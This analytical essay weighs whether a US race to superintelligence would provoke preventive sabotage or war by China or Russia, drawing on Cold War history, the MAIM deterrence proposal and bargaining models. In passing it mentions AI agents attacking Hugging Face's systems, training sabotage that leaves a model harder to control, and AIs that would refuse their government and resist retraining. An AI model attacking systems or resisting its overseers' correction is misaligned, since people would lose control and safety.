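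How sure the rival must be that the lead is decisive before it accepts a settlement depends on how good the offer is. Suppose its leaders value their present position at 100, the settlement at 60, and defeat at zero. If they refuse, they keep their position unless the lead is decisive, in which case they are defeated. Accepting is better only if they think there is more than a 40 percent chance that the lead is decisive. If they distrust the coalition and value the settlement at only 20, that figure rises to 80 percent. These numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out the option of attacking, but the example shows that a coalition whose promises are hard to believe needs much stronger proof of its military superiority.

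The leading country can also misjudge its lead. If the United States wrongly believed that it could disarm China, it might mistake a sensible Chinese refusal for a failure to understand the situation. It might then increase the pressure on a government that could still destroy American cities.

Overestimating the lead is probably the more dangerous mistake for the rival. After a refusal based on an underestimate, there may still be time to show it better evidence, but it could not undo an attack it launched because it overestimated the lead.

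### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 Soviet intelligence began Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. Officers in London were told to watch for unusual numbers of lighted windows at the Ministry of Defence. The KGB also had a computer model that scored the Soviet Union's overall power against that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. A score below 40 would have meant dangerous inferiority. A presidential advisory board on intelligence, reviewing the period in 1990, reported that the Soviet score had fallen to about 45 by 1984.

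In November 1983, NATO practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. US-Soviet relations were already very bad. Reagan had announced his missile defence programme in March, Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could strike Soviet targets within minutes. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and some prepared aircraft to carry nuclear bombs.

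Experts still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. In May 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders didn't believe war was imminent, and that much of the alarm was propaganda against the new missiles. According to the 1990 review, however, the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger" without realising it. The historian Simon Miles has since argued that Moscow knew Able Archer was an exercise and that the story of a near-war is largely a myth. Even the more alarming accounts don't show that any Soviet leader came close to ordering an attack.

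If the 1990 review was right, a government that felt it was falling behind mistook a routine exercise for a possible attack, and its opponent didn't notice. Good information probably helped keep the Soviets calm if Miles is right. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, later said he had told his superiors that NATO was not preparing to attack. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would try to remove spies like Rupp from the AI project. This would protect American algorithms but also make it harder for Beijing to learn that an attack it feared was not coming.

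The Soviet fears had some basis. According to East German intelligence sources that Green and Long cite, the United States had a secret programme in the early 1980s, called CANOPY WING, to interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. A losing rival in an AI race would have more reason to worry, since AI might improve such methods quickly. The comparison is limited, however, because the Soviets were looking for signs of an attack in the near future, whereas China might see no such signs and still fear what the United States could do in three years.

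### Demonstrations, inspections and a very large lead

Aschenbrenner and Amodei could reply that a big enough lead would be hard to miss. The United States could, for example, send Beijing the exact position of every Chinese missile submarine each day for a month. Nobody would have to be hurt, and Chinese officers could check the positions themselves. China might learn to hide its submarines again, but if the Americans kept finding them, its leaders would have good reason to think they could not win.

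A state can demonstrate a capability without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were effective and, according to Green and Long, apparently fed them false information about how stealth worked. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter it. But this kind of deception gives rivals a reason to distrust what they see. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of American missile defence tests from the same decade. Congressional auditors later found that the Pentagon had planned to fake a success in the early tests by blowing up the target if the interceptor passed close to it. The interceptors missed by too much for the trick to be used, and the auditors found that the plan had not affected the successful test in 1984.

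Inspections would be harder to fake. Brundage suggests accounting for most of a country's computing power, leaving only a small amount of "dark compute" whose use nobody can explain. Special hardware could also confirm facts about an AI system without revealing how it works. Kreps thinks that published test results and records of computing and energy use would help governments judge each other's progress, and that a fast but open race might therefore be safer than a slow and secret one. She accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up while its rival stayed secretive. Chinese inspectors could also confirm that the United States had a superintelligence without learning whether it could destroy China's missiles, and they would learn more about the datacentres that China might want to attack.

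Both sides would be most likely to recognise a decisive lead if it were very large. If the United States could find China's submarines at will, shoot down test missiles in front of Chinese observers, and put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit, it would not have to prove that every part of a disarming strike would work. Chinese leaders might still hope some warheads would get through, but few would think the race was close. They would also have seen the interceptors going up long before there were enough to stop China's missiles.

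## The incentive to attack before the lead can be used

While the United States was putting its interceptors into orbit, China's and Russia's missiles would still work. The third premise is that neither China nor Russia would attack during this period, which Aschenbrenner told Patel would be one of "insane vulnerability" for the leading side.

### The interval

Superintelligence would at first exist only as software in a few datacentres. It could design a missile defence, but people or machines would have to build it before it could shoot anything down. Aschenbrenner expects the AI to solve robotics first, which he thinks is mostly a software problem. In the meantime, factory workers in smart glasses and earphones would follow its instructions, and robots would soon replace them.

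He is "pretty confident" that two years of superintelligence, with robots, would give the United States a thirty-year lead in weapons. He also hopes for a two-year lead over China, so by his figures the new defences would be ready at about the time China built its own superintelligence. Pimpale estimates that a disarming strike would take two to five years to prepare, which suggests the defences might take longer than two years. In that case, the United States would lose its lead before they were ready.

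The interval could also be shorter. *Situational Awareness* suggests that the first superintelligences might cripple an enemy's forces by hacking, or use a few drones to threaten its leaders with instant death. Aschenbrenner compares this to the few hundred Spaniards who overthrew the Aztec Empire with a modest technological advantage, some disease and cunning strategy. A short interval would give China less time to attack, but Chinese planners who expected one would have reason to act earlier, when they knew less about what the Americans had.

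China could also act before superintelligence exists. The giant cluster would take years to build and would be visible to satellites throughout. If China attacked the cluster before it was finished, the United States would not yet have a superintelligence to help it respond. But China's leaders would have to risk a war over a machine that might never work as promised.

### The rival's options

A government that wanted to stop the American project could start with actions that are common between states and escalate to ones that could start a nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a ladder of such actions, from spying to "broader hostilities". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

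China's mildest option is to steal the American model or its algorithms, which might let it keep up without attacking anyone. Governments rarely go to war over spying. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that this creates a dilemma for the United States. If its security is poor, rivals can catch up through theft, but if its security is good, they may have to use force. Aschenbrenner's plan begins by locking down the laboratories, which would take away China's safest option. It would also gather the work in a few guarded places, making it easier to destroy in one attack.

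The next option is covert sabotage. Hackers or blackmailed employees could tamper with training data or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model performed poorly. Hendrycks and his co-authors note that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the developers might not realise they had been attacked. Such sabotage would probably delay the project rather than end it. Stuxnet destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. If the Americans discovered the sabotage, they might sabotage Chinese datacentres in return, which Aschenbrenner already wants them to prepare to do. A saboteur could also make a very capable model harder to control without making it much weaker, which would endanger both countries.

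China could also slow the project without touching American territory by invading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. When Patel asked why China would not do this once it saw that it was losing, Aschenbrenner agreed that it might look appealing. He said that specialists speak of the "terrible twenties" because American naval capacity will reach a low point late in the decade, about when China wants its forces to be ready. He also expects AGI around then. He compared the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan to having most of the world's uranium in Berlin during the Cold War.

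An invasion or blockade of Taiwan would work slowly, because it would cut off new chips but leave those already in American datacentres running. If the United States already had superintelligence, China would start a major war without removing the immediate danger, so this option makes more sense years earlier, while the Americans are still short of chips. A blockade would be less drastic than an invasion. China could tighten or relax it, and Washington would have to decide whether to fire first.

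American export controls make both options a little more attractive to China, because it loses less if Taiwan's factories stop when it already cannot buy their best chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more of its own chips. That would leave China with less to gain from a blockade, but it might also weaken America's reasons for defending Taiwan.

Conventional strikes on datacentres would be faster. Nobody can currently protect an above-ground datacentre from hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and the power stations and cooling equipment it needs are also easy to damage. China might use missiles, commandos or smuggled drones. But the attack would have to do a great deal of damage. A six-month delay would still leave a country that had been two years ahead with an eighteen-month lead, and copies of the model might survive elsewhere. To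 remove the lead, China might have to hit several datacentres and chip factories at once, which would look like the start of a general war. American officers would also have no reliable way to tell whether a long-range missile from China carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

A nuclear threat could stop the project without an attack. Beijing or Moscow might announce that it would treat the completion of a particular computing cluster, or the first large batch of interceptors in orbit, as the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Washington could then stop, admit inspectors, or carry on. If it carried on, the government that made the threat would have to back down or act, probably with both sides' forces already on alert.

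The last option is to use nuclear weapons. An all-out attack would be suicidal, since American submarines would survive to retaliate. But Katzke and Futerman think an adversary might believe it could keep a war limited even if it used tactical nuclear weapons against datacentres. They note that Russian military planners have discussed limited nuclear strikes. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but its recent build-up has made some American analysts doubt this.

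Russia would have fewer choices than China. It cannot threaten Taiwan, and stolen models would help it less because it has little computing power to run them. It does have skilled hackers, who have broken into the email of Microsoft executives, and it has the largest nuclear arsenal. Russia might therefore turn to nuclear threats sooner than China.

### Nuclear retaliation for an attack on a datacentre

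Aschenbrenner cites West Berlin as a precedent for protecting the datacentres with nuclear threats. The city lay deep inside East Germany, and its small Western garrison could not have held off the Soviet army. Eisenhower and Kennedy therefore threatened nuclear war if the Soviets tried to take it. Aschenbrenner told Patel that it was "kind of insane that that went well".

A threat made to protect datacentres would be easier to believe in one respect, because a president would be defending American territory rather than part of a foreign city. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review also said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a major non-nuclear attack on civilian infrastructure.

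In other respects, a threat to answer an attack on a datacentre with nuclear weapons would be harder to believe than the threat that protected West Berlin. A Soviet attack on the city would have killed or captured thousands of American, British and French soldiers, and a president could hardly have ignored that. A remote datacentre might have only a few dozen people in it at night. Few presidents would start a nuclear war over a datacentre, however valuable, when the enemy could destroy American cities in reply.

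A losing rival would also believe that it had more at stake than the Soviet Union did in Berlin. The Soviet Union disliked having a Western outpost in East Germany but could tolerate it, while the rival would see the AI in the datacentre as intolerable. If contests between nuclear powers favour the side that cares more, as Fearon argues, the American threat would be weaker than it was in Berlin.

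Even in Berlin, the threat did not stop the Soviets from pressuring the West in smaller ways. In 1948 they blocked the roads, railways and canals into the western sectors, and the Western powers answered with an airlift. In 1961 East Germany built a wall through the city. Kennedy accepted it because it did not cut off Western access, and he thought it much better than a war. China could look for similar steps against an AI project that are too small to justify a nuclear response.

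Sabotage is the most obvious way for China to attack. Aschenbrenner himself told Patel that China could attack a datacentre without anyone being able to prove it. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that the United States will identify them as the saboteurs and, if it does, a 5 percent chance that it will use nuclear weapons. The risk of nuclear retaliation is then 2.5 percent, which they might accept if they otherwise expected to lose their own deterrent. An open missile attack that killed hundreds of people would be much riskier. The nuclear threat would therefore probably deter open attacks more effectively than sabotage, which China would be more likely to choose.

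It may also become harder to tell who is responsible for an attack. If a datacentre were attacked the way OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, investigators would have to consider whether a foreign government, criminals or a malfunctioning AI did it. A president would need to be very sure who was responsible before responding with nuclear weapons, and establishing that could take weeks.

A recent case shows how such a threat can fail. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to destroy or damage nuclear-capable bombers. Russia's published policy lists attacks that would disrupt its nuclear response among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, but Russia did not use them. The comparison is imperfect, since the two countries were already at war and Russia kept most of its nuclear forces. Still, the attack was open, it hit part of a nuclear arsenal,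 and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons.

A threat to destroy China's datacentres in return would be more believable than a nuclear one. But it would be less frightening to a losing rival, because a government that expected American superintelligence to make its own AI nearly worthless would lose little if that AI were attacked. The threat would work better against a China that still thought it could catch up.

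### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and his co-authors also think that datacentres are vulnerable, but they want them to stay vulnerable. Their thesis, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is that states will sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and that the threat of sabotage deters such bids. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction. They believe that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers recognise it.

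Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger everyone, while one that kept control could dominate everyone else. Either way, other states would have a strong reason to stop it, and sabotage is much easier than building a superintelligence. A government that understood this would expect to lose its investment and so would not make the attempt. They direct this argument against proposals for an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, and they write that China "would not sit idle" and wait to accept American terms. If they are right, the third premise is false.

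They do not think the United States could protect itself by burying its datacentres. Construction would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, cooling would be very difficult, and spies could still get in. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, or threaten something else the United States valued. They would like governments to agree not to fortify their datacentres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

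MAIM requires a state to attack during peacetime, based on evidence about what a rival's computers may soon be able to do, because it may be too late to act once the danger is obvious. Under mutual assured destruction, by contrast, neither side has to act unless the other launches its missiles, and a launch is fairly easy to recognise.

The thesis soon attracted critics. In April 2025 David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the changes MAIM would need to work as deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney published a critique titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and analysts at RAND published a commentary on MAIM. The main objections concern detection, thresholds, dispersed computing and escalation.

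A rival would find it difficult to detect that a project is close to success. Algorithms don't show up on satellite images, and Aschenbrenner's locked-down laboratories would be hard to spy on. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that most AI companies are easy to penetrate, since one unknown flaw in Slack or an iPhone would be enough. They also expect the threat of sabotage to help states demand inspections. They suggest, while admitting the idea is speculative, that AI systems might carry out these inspections and report only whether a datacentre was breaking the rules, so that no secrets leaked.

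Even a well-informed government would still have to decide when to attack. Datacentres that train dangerous models also run ordinary commercial services, and no single test shows when a bid for dominance has begun. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about fully autonomous AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without people. States could watch for this, but the change could be gradual. Amodei says AI is already speeding up its own development. A rival might tolerate each small step and never find a good moment to attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to discuss the thresholds in advance and to make their readiness to sabotage widely known.

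Computing may also become too dispersed for sabotage to work. A developer can spread its work over many sites and keep copies of a model in several of them. Hendrycks and his co-authors answer this fairly well for the next few years, because the largest projects need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and most of that computing power is in large datacentres. They accept that AI development may later need less concentrated computing, and hope that inspections could then partly replace sabotage. A saboteur would still have to succeed repeatedly, because a developer could recover from several failures and would need to finish only once.

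The most serious objection is that sabotage could lead to war. The attacked state may strike back, and the two states may disagree about whether the first attack was justified. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building datacentres far from cities, agreeing on a clear ladder of escalation and relying on cyberattacks, which they expect to make missile strikes unnecessary. Yet their ladder ends with attacks on many datacentres and threats to other assets. They need these last steps if sabotage fails, which is also when the attacker would be most frightened.

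If the critics are right that quiet sabotage would not work, that does little to help Aschenbrenner's plan. MAIM would be a poor way to prevent a bid for dominance, but a losing rival would still want to stop the American project and would have to choose between the offer and a more violent attack. The rival's chances of successful sabotage would also shrink over time if American AI improved at defending networks, so it would be under pressure to act early.

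### The assumptions behind the race

According to Katzke and Futerman, the case for racing to superintelligence assumes that the first state to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to protect their own survival. Without trying to show that either assumption is true, they argue that if both are, a Chinese government would see the American project as a threat to its existence and might well attack it. They call such attacks pre-emptive, but most would be preventive, since no American attack would be imminent.

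Katzke and Futerman argue that China could have reason to attack before the United States can use its lead, even if China's leaders are not suicidal. China could use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or a few small nuclear weapons, and count on the United States wanting to avoid a nuclear war. If the attack could remove the American lead, China might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman add that advocates of racing have given China and Russia reason to worry, because Amodei openly calls for military superiority and an "eternal 1991".

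In a joint statement in 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to remove the incentives for a first nuclear strike, partly by giving priority to weapons that would survive one. Chinese strategists also think stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A superintelligence that could find and destroy a rival's survivable weapons would end that vulnerability for the country that owned it.

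Katzke and Futerman can see only three ways for the United States to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war:

1. **China and Russia do not realise what superintelligence could do.** In that case they are not racing to build it, and the United States has much less reason to race against them.
2. **The United States hides its progress.** The project's energy use, supply chains and staff would be very hard to conceal. Aschenbrenner also wants China to see that it is losing.
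3. **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** It would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

If this argument is right, Aschenbrenner is much too optimistic about nuclear war. He expects the American lead to become so obvious that China negotiates, but China would have to learn of the danger before the United States could protect itself from a Chinese attack. The United States could rule out such an attack only by gaining the ability to defeat China's deterrent before China knew it was close to doing so. A project that needs a hundred gigawatts of electricity is very unlikely to stay that secret, and the secrecy would leave no time to offer China a deal.

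Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to superintelligence, in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is fairly weak evidence, because the players knew the rules of the game and the importance of the technology, and they were not risking their own cities.

Their main argument shows more convincingly that China would have a motive to attack than that it would attack. A rational government would also ask whether an attack could succeed, and whether a settlement would be safer than fighting or waiting. The assumption that governments are well informed may also be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction before anyone has seen it, and that this may make preventive war less likely.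 But a Chinese government that did not believe in superintelligence would have no reason to accept Aschenbrenner's offer either. If it changed its mind suddenly because American AI had visibly started to improve itself, it might have only months to decide what to do.

### When states have attacked

Governments have often considered preventive attacks, and a few cases come close to the position of a losing rival.

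| Year | Who considered an attack | Target | Did the target's owner have nuclear weapons? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Japan | The American fleet | No | Japan attacked |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet missiles in Cuba | Yes | The United States blockaded Cuba and then made a deal |
| 1963–64 | United States | China's nuclear programme | No | The United States did not attack |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China's nuclear sites | Yes, a small arsenal | The Soviet Union hinted at an attack but did not carry it out |
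| 1981 | Israel | A reactor in Iraq | No | Israel attacked |
| 2007 | Israel | A reactor in Syria | No | Israel attacked |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Iran's nuclear facilities | No | Both attacked |

Japan in 1941 is the best example of a state that attacked because it was falling behind. Its navy expected to fall from about 70 percent of American strength that year to about 30 percent by 1944. Washington would have restored trade if Japan had withdrawn from China, but Japan's leaders thought withdrawal would amount to surrender. Many of them doubted they could win a long war and hoped early victories would persuade the Americans to compromise, which would keep the war limited. A Chinese government that attacked a few datacentres, thinking it could contain the war that followed, would be making a similar bet. Unlike Japan, however, it would have to fear that the United States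 could destroy its cities within an hour.

China's own nuclear programme is the main counterexample. In 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out Khrushchev about joint action to stop it, but Khrushchev was not interested. American officials studied options including air strikes and covert attacks. In September 1964 Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb a month later. The Americans expected that an attack would only delay the programme, and some thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the military balance much.

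The Soviet Union came closer in 1969. After deadly border fighting with China that March, Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear sites, and one asked an American diplomat how the United States would react. The Chinese government took the threat seriously enough to move its leaders out of Beijing. The Soviet Union was far stronger, and China had only a small nuclear arsenal, but the Soviets did not attack. Historians disagree about whether they seriously intended to or only wanted to force China to negotiate over the border, which China agreed to do that autumn.

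These two decisions are encouraging, but the stronger side made both. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union thought a Chinese bomb would make its own arsenal useless, so they could let China go ahead and still deter it, as they did for decades. A rival losing the AI race would expect to be unable to deter the winner if it waited.

The Soviet Union in the 1980s is a closer comparison. Its economy was falling behind, and Reagan wanted a missile defence that would make its missiles obsolete. Soviet leaders protested, studied cheap countermeasures and tried to negotiate limits on the defence, but they did not attack it. But the programme was many years from working, if it could ever work, so they had time to find out that they did not need to attack.

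Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks as harmless as building a datacentre. The leaders who ordered the attack would have to explain to their own people and allies why they had risked a nuclear war, and they could not be sure of stopping the project. Bismarck is supposed to have compared preventive war to committing suicide for fear of death. If leaders wait, the technology may disappoint, a spy may steal the algorithms, or the other side may never use its advantage.

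Rendall and his co-authors nevertheless think that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and cite the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even, although the missiles in Cuba would not have removed the American deterrent. If he would take such a risk over those missiles, a Chinese leader might take one over superintelligence. But Kennedy rejected the air strike that many of his advisers first wanted, chose a blockade, and later secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

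The record therefore gives some reason to think that leaders will avoid near-certain destruction, even when their country is losing ground. All the attacks in the table were against countries without nuclear weapons. But there are few cases, and in none did a nuclear state believe it was about to lose its ability to retaliate. The table also covers only air strikes and open war, which are near the top of the escalation ladder. Israel and the United States used Stuxnet against Iran years before either bombed the country. A Chinese leader who would never order a missile attack on Texas might still approve a plan to ruin a training run, especially if the Americans were unlikely to find out who had done it.

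## Whether the losing side has reason to accept the offer

A Chinese leader thinking of sabotaging an American training run would have to compare that with the alternatives, including the coalition's offer. The fourth premise is that the rival would find this offer worth accepting. For that to be true, the terms must be better than what the rival could get by attacking, and the rival must expect the coalition to honour them even after the coalition is strong enough to break them.

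### Why the promise is hard to believe

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments that agree on who would probably win could both do better by dividing the stakes accordingly instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some settlement to war, but one side will later have reason to break it and nobody can make that side keep its word.

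Fearon models preventive war as a dispute over something that yields benefits year after year, such as territory. In each period the rising state demands a share, and the declining state accepts or fights. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as the declining state would concede without a war, and it cannot commit in advance to demanding less. The most it can credibly offer in an earlier period is all of that period's benefits, which may be worth less to the declining state than a war it still has a fair chance of winning.

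In Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. This can happen without either side being mistaken about the other's strength or intentions. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that the rising state would like to give a guarantee and the declining state would like to accept it, but both know that it will be worthless once the rising state dominates.

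Before the First World War, Russia might have calmed Austria and Germany by promising to show restraint in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise wasn't worth proposing because it was so obviously unenforceable. A stronger Russia could have pursued a more aggressive policy there without a war, because Austria would have had to tolerate it. Russia would have been drawn into that policy whatever it had originally intended.

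Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, compares how far power will shift with how much a war would destroy. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning a war will increase by Δ, and fighting destroys a fraction d of whatever is in dispute. If both states care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d

For example, if the rising state's chance of winning will go from 50 to 100 percent, Δ is 0.5, and the declining state does better by fighting if the war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. If the war would destroy more than half, no shift is large enough to make fighting better, because Δ cannot exceed 1. A general nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so under this condition a losing rival has no reason to start one. It may still have reason to launch a limited attack that leaves most of the stakes intact.

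States sign treaties with stronger states partly because a state that breaks a treaty usually loses trade or allies. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, argues that superintelligence could remove this restraint. It estimates a more than 50% chance that a country that built superintelligence alone would gain a decisive advantage. By definition, other countries could then do little to punish it for breaking its word.

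Accepting the offer would also weaken the rival further, since it would have to stop its own superintelligence project and limit its computing power. Fearon describes a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin asked Finland for small islands he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. They lost the war that followed and gave up more land than Stalin had demanded, but Finland remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to admit Soviet troops in autumn 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940.

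### A worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose the rival values its present position at 50, domination by the coalition at −50, and a promise that the coalition keeps at 30. If it attacks and succeeds, it keeps its present position, and if the attack fails, the coalition dominates it. An attack that has a 0.4 chance of success and costs 10 is then worth

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−50) − 10 = −20

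Let q be the probability that the coalition keeps its promise. Accepting the offer is worth 30q − 50(1 − q), or 80q − 50, which is better than attacking when q is above 0.375. The rival could therefore think the coalition will probably cheat and still accept, because the attack would probably fail.

| Cost of the attack | Value of attacking | Chance of a kept promise needed for the rival to accept |
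|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15 | About 0.44 |
| 10 | −20 | 0.375 |
| 30 | −40 | 0.125 |
| 60 | −70 | None, because the rival never attacks |

If attacking would bring the rival a loss of 60, it is worse than certain domination, so the rival would not attack even if it were sure that the coalition was lying. In this example, the same is true of any attack that would bring a loss of more than 40. The most tempting attacks are therefore limited ones that would bring the rival only small losses, such as sabotage that the Americans might not trace.

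The rival's decision depends on an attack's chance of success as well as its cost. If an attack costing 10 had a 0.7 chance of success, the rival would accept the offer only if it thought the coalition had more than a 0.75 chance of keeping its promise. At a 0.9 chance of success, the attack would be worth 30, as much as a promise that was certain to be kept. The coalition could therefore encourage the rival to accept as much by protecting its datacentres, which would lower an attack's chance of success, as by making its promises more believable.

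The model's main omission is escalation. It assumes a fixed loss to the rival from attacking, but a small act of sabotage could lead to retaliation and eventually to nuclear war. Suppose the rival values nuclear war at −5,000, and an attack that would otherwise mean a loss of 5 has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war. This adds about 50 to the expected loss, and the rival does not attack. If its leaders put the chance at 0.1 percent, the risk adds only 5, and the total expected loss is 10, as in the original example. The decision could therefore depend on a very small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

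The model also gives the rival only two choices, attacking or accepting. The rival could instead sign the agreement and continue its sabotage in secret, or delay its answer while it looked for a better option. A successful attack might only postpone the coalition's victory, in which case the attack would be worth less to the rival than it is in the model. The coalition would probably be less generous to a rival whose attack had failed.

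### Ways to make the promise credible

Fearon suggests that a rising state may have reason to give up some of its future strength, because that could prevent an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, develops this idea into a model in which states bargain over both territory and the resources that would decide a war. In the basic version, war never happens, however large or fast the expected shift in power, because the rising state can hand over enough strength now that it will have no reason to break the agreement later.

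Chadefaux points to demilitarised zones and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Another of his examples shows how such a concession can fail. On 30 July 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war on France four days later. The withdrawal did nothing about Russia's growing army, which worried German leaders more.

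By this reasoning, the coalition would have to give up part of its lead, not just promise to use it gently. The surest way would be to leave the rival's nuclear deterrent intact. The coalition could agree not to build a large missile defence or track the rival's submarines, and the rival could then punish it for breaking its other promises. Suppose this raised the rival's worst outcome in the example from −50 to 25. An attack would then be worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 25 − 10, or 25. The rival would also get 25 if it accepted the offer and the coalition broke its promises, so it would have no reason to attack even if it did not trust the coalition at all.

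Smaller concessions would achieve much less. If the worst outcome improved only to −25, the probability needed for acceptance would fall only from 0.375 to about 0.36. The concession makes a broken promise less harmful, but it also makes a failed attack less harmful, and the two effects nearly cancel. To lower the probability much further, the coalition would have to leave the rival almost as secure as it is now.

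That would take away most of the coalition's power to dictate terms. An American president would also have to explain to voters why their cities should remain exposed to missiles that the country could learn to stop. Although the rival could count interceptors, it could not see whether a superintelligence had already designed a better way to find submarines. It might worry that the coalition could restore its advantage within months of deciding to.

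Sharing computing power would let China run advanced AI, which could help it notice a breach and respond. But Aschenbrenner's reasoning implies limiting China's share to well below a quarter of the total, which would leave the coalition with most of the ability to break out of the agreement. He told Patel that nuclear arms control succeeded in the 1980s because both sides kept so many warheads that cheating hardly mattered. With computing power divided so unequally, the United States could tolerate a little Chinese cheating, but American cheating might be disastrous for China.

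Computing power is also harder to give away than missiles. Chadefaux's basic model assumes that the resources states use to fight do not make them richer, but chips used to design weapons can also be used to design medicines. If the United States gave up enough chips to reassure China, it would lose some of the benefits it had hoped to share. Chadefaux adds that other countries can make such bargains too risky. For example, American weakness that reassured China might encourage Russia.

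Inspectors could tell China that the coalition was building forbidden weapons, but they could not stop the work. Inspections would be most useful if China still had some means of responding, such as a working deterrent, because they would give it time to respond before the new weapons were ready. Without such means, China could not act on the warning.

The AIs that Aschenbrenner expects to enforce the agreement could bind the United States only if they were able to act against the American government, perhaps by shutting down datacentres used to break the rules. China would also need to know that nobody in Washington had a hidden way to override the AIs. This would be very hard to prove to China, which would have weaker AI and would have to rely on American technology to restrain the United States.

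*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests two other possibilities. AI might make lie detection good enough to show whether leaders intend to keep their treaties. Or developers might use Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, to build a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country overpower others. Lie detection would help if the rival mainly doubted the current leaders' honesty. But in Fearon's model, the agreement fails even though the leaders are honest about their intentions, because they or their successors will later have reason to break it. An AI that refused to help would address this problem more directly, provided the government could not retrain or replace it.

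American law and politics might provide some restraint too. In Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the constitution, the courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders make the government a safer owner of superintelligence than a private company. He notes that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to. Those institutions protect Americans from their own government much more than they protect foreign governments from it. A new president or Congress can also abandon an agreement that the previous one meant to keep.

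Aschenbrenner models the inner coalition on the Quebec Agreement, which shows how easily an agreement to share technology can fail. In 1946 Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, and many of the members who voted for it did not know about the agreement. Britain had to build its own bomb, and in 1948 it gave up its right to be consulted before the United States used one. If Washington could treat its closest ally this way, Beijing would have reason to want guarantees beyond a signed agreement.

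American allies could help guarantee the settlement. The United States depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so allies that wanted the settlement to last could threaten to withhold supplies if Washington broke it. Their influence would be greatest before the United States had enough chips and factories of its own. China would still have to believe that these allies would side with it in a dispute with Washington.

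### Noninterference and the promotion of democracy

China's leaders might not want what the democracies promised, even if they fully believed the promise. Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, supports the entente strategy and describes how it could end Communist Party rule. The democracies would first offer China AI-enhanced goods and services if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens who had learned about the benefits of democracy would build a movement strong enough to achieve reform.

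Corr presents this plan as peaceful, and it might be very good for most Chinese people, but for the party's leaders, accepting the goods would be the first step towards losing power. Corr also suggests that they might voluntarily lift censorship in return for the enormous benefits of AI, but he does not explain why they would prefer those benefits to staying in office. Chinese officials could read Amodei's own essay in much the same way.

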